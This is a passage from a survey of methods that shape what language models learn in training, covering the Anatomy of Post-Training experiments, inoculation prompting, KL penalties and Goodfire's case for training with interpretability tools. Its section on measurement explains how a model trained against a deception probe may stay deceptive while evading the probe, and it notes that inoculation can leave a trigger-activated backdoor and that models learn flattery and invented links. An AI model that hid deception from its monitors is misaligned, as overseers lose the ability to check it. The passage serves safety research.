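On the original Dolci data, the researchers first tried to reduce excessive formatting. They targeted bold type, long dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables, one at a time, and measured how far each intervention returned the model to its behaviour before DPO. For example, if bold type appeared in 20% of answers before DPO, 50% after ordinary DPO and 26% after DPO with an intervention, the recovery would be 80%.

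Word filtering and reward shaping worked best, and they generally had little effect on OLMES scores. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers detected the target. Simple classifiers trained to detect one kind of formatting responded to formatting in general, so an intervention against bold type also reduced tables and emoji. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more specific, but interventions that used them reduced formatting less overall. One feature may respond to bold type only in a particular context, so blocking it leaves other bold type unaffected.

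A developer who wants plainer answers in general might welcome the broader effect, but one who wants fewer emoji and just as many tables would not. In the formatting test, the method could also be compared with a simple text search. The researchers counted formatting by searching for the relevant characters, and the same search could select the words to remove from the training data. If that worked equally well, developers would not need to look inside the model.

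Next, the researchers tried to restore refusals of harmful requests in four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Ordinary DPO had made these models refuse fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's improvement on OLMES. Increasing λ could also make the models refuse more harmful requests than they had before DPO, whereas filtering could only stop the data from weakening their refusals.

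Steering was less successful. When the researchers steered the model towards refusal while it processed the chosen answers, the refusal vector had less effect on the model's behaviour after training. A new vector calculated from the trained model was also weaker than expected, though by less. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers instead worked better and left the vector more usable. Some of those answers are refusals, so ordinary DPO teaches the model not to refuse. Steering on them accounts for the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so the model learns less of this behaviour.

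The narrow behaviours were the hardest to change. The researchers reported their best intervention for each of four behaviours: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognising benchmarks and inventing web links. All four fell on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

The fan fiction case shows one reason for the failures. The researchers removed the relevant preference pairs, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour. They found many more examples of it in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data. Related examples in the preference data may have strengthened what the model had already learned. Flattery in general was also common before DPO. Stronger reward shaping returned it roughly to its earlier level, and even stronger shaping lowered OLMES scores without reducing flattery further.

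Strengthening a trait was easier when the data contained a clear signal for it. Increasing λ in reward shaping made a model steadily more playful, but its scores on the OLMES capability benchmarks fell roughly in proportion.

These results show that the interventions can change which behaviours a model learns. They are weaker evidence that the internal description of a concept is necessary for this effect. Repeating the main experiments with a random direction of the same size as a control would help test this.

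### Methods that do not look inside the model

Developers can use inoculation prompting without access to a model's activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that adding a single instruction to the training data effectively reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. In another paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models still learn the intended skills. They argue that changing a prompt is simpler than steering activations during training.

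For the planted habits, inoculation prompting worked about as well as the methods that use the model's internals. In the experiments on refusals, Bhalla and colleagues could not get consistent improvements with it and left it out of their results. Inoculation can also leave a backdoor, meaning that the unwanted behaviour returns when a prompt contains a certain trigger. One attempt to reduce this risk, *Inoculation Adapters*, replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights trained to express the unwanted trait.

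Filtering also has a drawback when good and bad behaviour occur in the same examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that removing such examples discards useful training data and may leave only a small clean set. Steering and reward shaping keep the examples, which is an advantage if these methods can separate the two behaviours.

A KL penalty needs even less information, because developers don't have to identify the unwanted trait. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) adds a KL penalty that grows as the fine-tuned model's predictions move away from the original model's. Like weight decay, this is a general restraint, and it discourages every change in the model's answers, including those developers want. The paper tests it alongside preventative steering, inoculation prompting and mixing safety examples into the training data.

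*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also compares several methods, including KL penalties, preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and ordinary inoculation prompting. It tries three strengths of KL penalty and uses the best one for each task. For preventative steering, it tries strengths of 1 and 5 and uses 5, which worked better. Comparisons like this can show whether access to activations brings an additional benefit.

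### Goodfire's case for guiding training

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to make such interventions a normal part of training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), its researcher Thomas McGrath compares current training to guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. He proposes that they inspect what each example would teach and choose which parts the model should learn.

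His illustration is a text that solves mathematical problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics and also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, the researchers compute a score for each feature f in a sparse autoencoder:

score of f = average over positions t of a(t,f) × (v_f · g_t)

Here a(t,f) is how active the feature is at position t in the text, v_f is its direction, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations. The scores show which features the example would affect, and labels on the features connect them to ideas such as arithmetic or pirate speech. A person could then choose which lesson to keep. McGrath also suggests a language model could make these choices for every example, following a written set of principles.

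According to McGrath, deleting the pirate features from the gradient doesn't work because the model learns to represent the same behaviour in another way. He argues that successful methods must avoid working against gradient descent. Preventative steering fits this principle, since it reduces the pressure to learn a behaviour instead of blocking one way of representing it.

McGrath acknowledges that current methods mostly shape relatively simple behaviours. A feature's meaning can also drift as the weights change, so an explanation calculated at the start of training may become outdated. His essay is an argument for a research programme, and most of its claims about faster learning and better control are predictions.

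Goodfire has a commercial interest in those predictions. It published the essay on the same day as an announcement of new investment. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. McGrath is also a co-author of *Anatomy of Post-Training*, so the most detailed experiments are not independent of the company's case. But the paper reports several failures, which makes its results more credible.

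### Whether training spoils the measurement

The main objection is that training a model to score well on a measure can make the measure uninformative. Suppose researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect deception. If they then train the model to lower the probe's score, the model may become more honest, or it may remain deceptive but represent deception in a way the probe no longer detects. Some researchers call this use of interpretability "the most forbidden technique".

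Explanation penalties fail in the same way when a network changes its attributions but not its decisions. The consequences may be worse with a probe, because developers might also rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way, but argues that the design matters. In its work on reducing hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), the probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, and its output served as a reward. Training could change what the model wrote, but not how the frozen copy represented the text. The company reports that this reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens (words or word fragments) of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

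Running a probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents the most direct way of fooling the probe, but the model could still learn to write false statements that the probe fails to recognise. Checking the statements against reliable sources would reveal whether this had happened. Also, one probe continuing to work on hallucinations is limited evidence that probes would work on deception, where the errors may be harder to verify.

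The company also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Fast tools would guide training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. This would help if the tools failed in different ways. McGrath concedes that many of them rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits their independence.

Incomplete explanations make the problem harder. The sparse autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used accounted for 83% of the variation in the model's activations on the Dolci preference data. Training could act through the remaining 17%, or through features with misleading labels. Their steering experiment weakened the refusal vector, which is direct evidence that an intervention can damage the internal signal it uses. The better result from steering on rejected answers supports Goodfire's claim that some designs avoid much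 of this damage.

Other researchers take positions between these two. A commenter in the online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that some ways of connecting interpretability to a reward would make safety problems worse, while others could be useful. The commenter wants a theory for telling them apart, and expects it to look quite different from Goodfire's work.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the work on concept ablation fine-tuning, defends this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether using such methods on the most capable models would do more good than harm, but thinks researchers should find out. He expects little immediate risk or benefit, because the methods would be hard to fit into leading companies' highly optimised training systems. His argument supports controlled experiments, but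 doesn't settle whether anyone should use the results in deployed models.

### From separate steps to a working system

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a complete system that would monitor a chosen quantity during training, intervene when it crossed a limit set in advance, and then check that the unwanted behaviour did not return. Work on persona vectors provides versions of these steps for fine-tuning, but no published system carries out the whole process at scale.

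Researchers have tested some data interventions in larger experiments. In one line of work, they used sparse autoencoders to label individual words or word fragments, trained efficient classifiers on those labels, and removed the selected text before the main training run. This suppressed unwanted capabilities with less damage to useful ones than removing whole documents did. The method also became more effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range of scale. The survey warns that removing data can have unexpected effects on what remains. In one experiment, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise other people's.

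Another approach is to build concepts into the model from the beginning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, and added a layer that connects those concepts directly to the model's output. Developers can then strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining.

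The company reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. To measure the concept layer's effect on performance more directly, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it. The layer made scaling slightly less efficient, but this disadvantage did not grow with more computation. These results suggest that a model can be made easier to inspect and control with a modest loss in performance.
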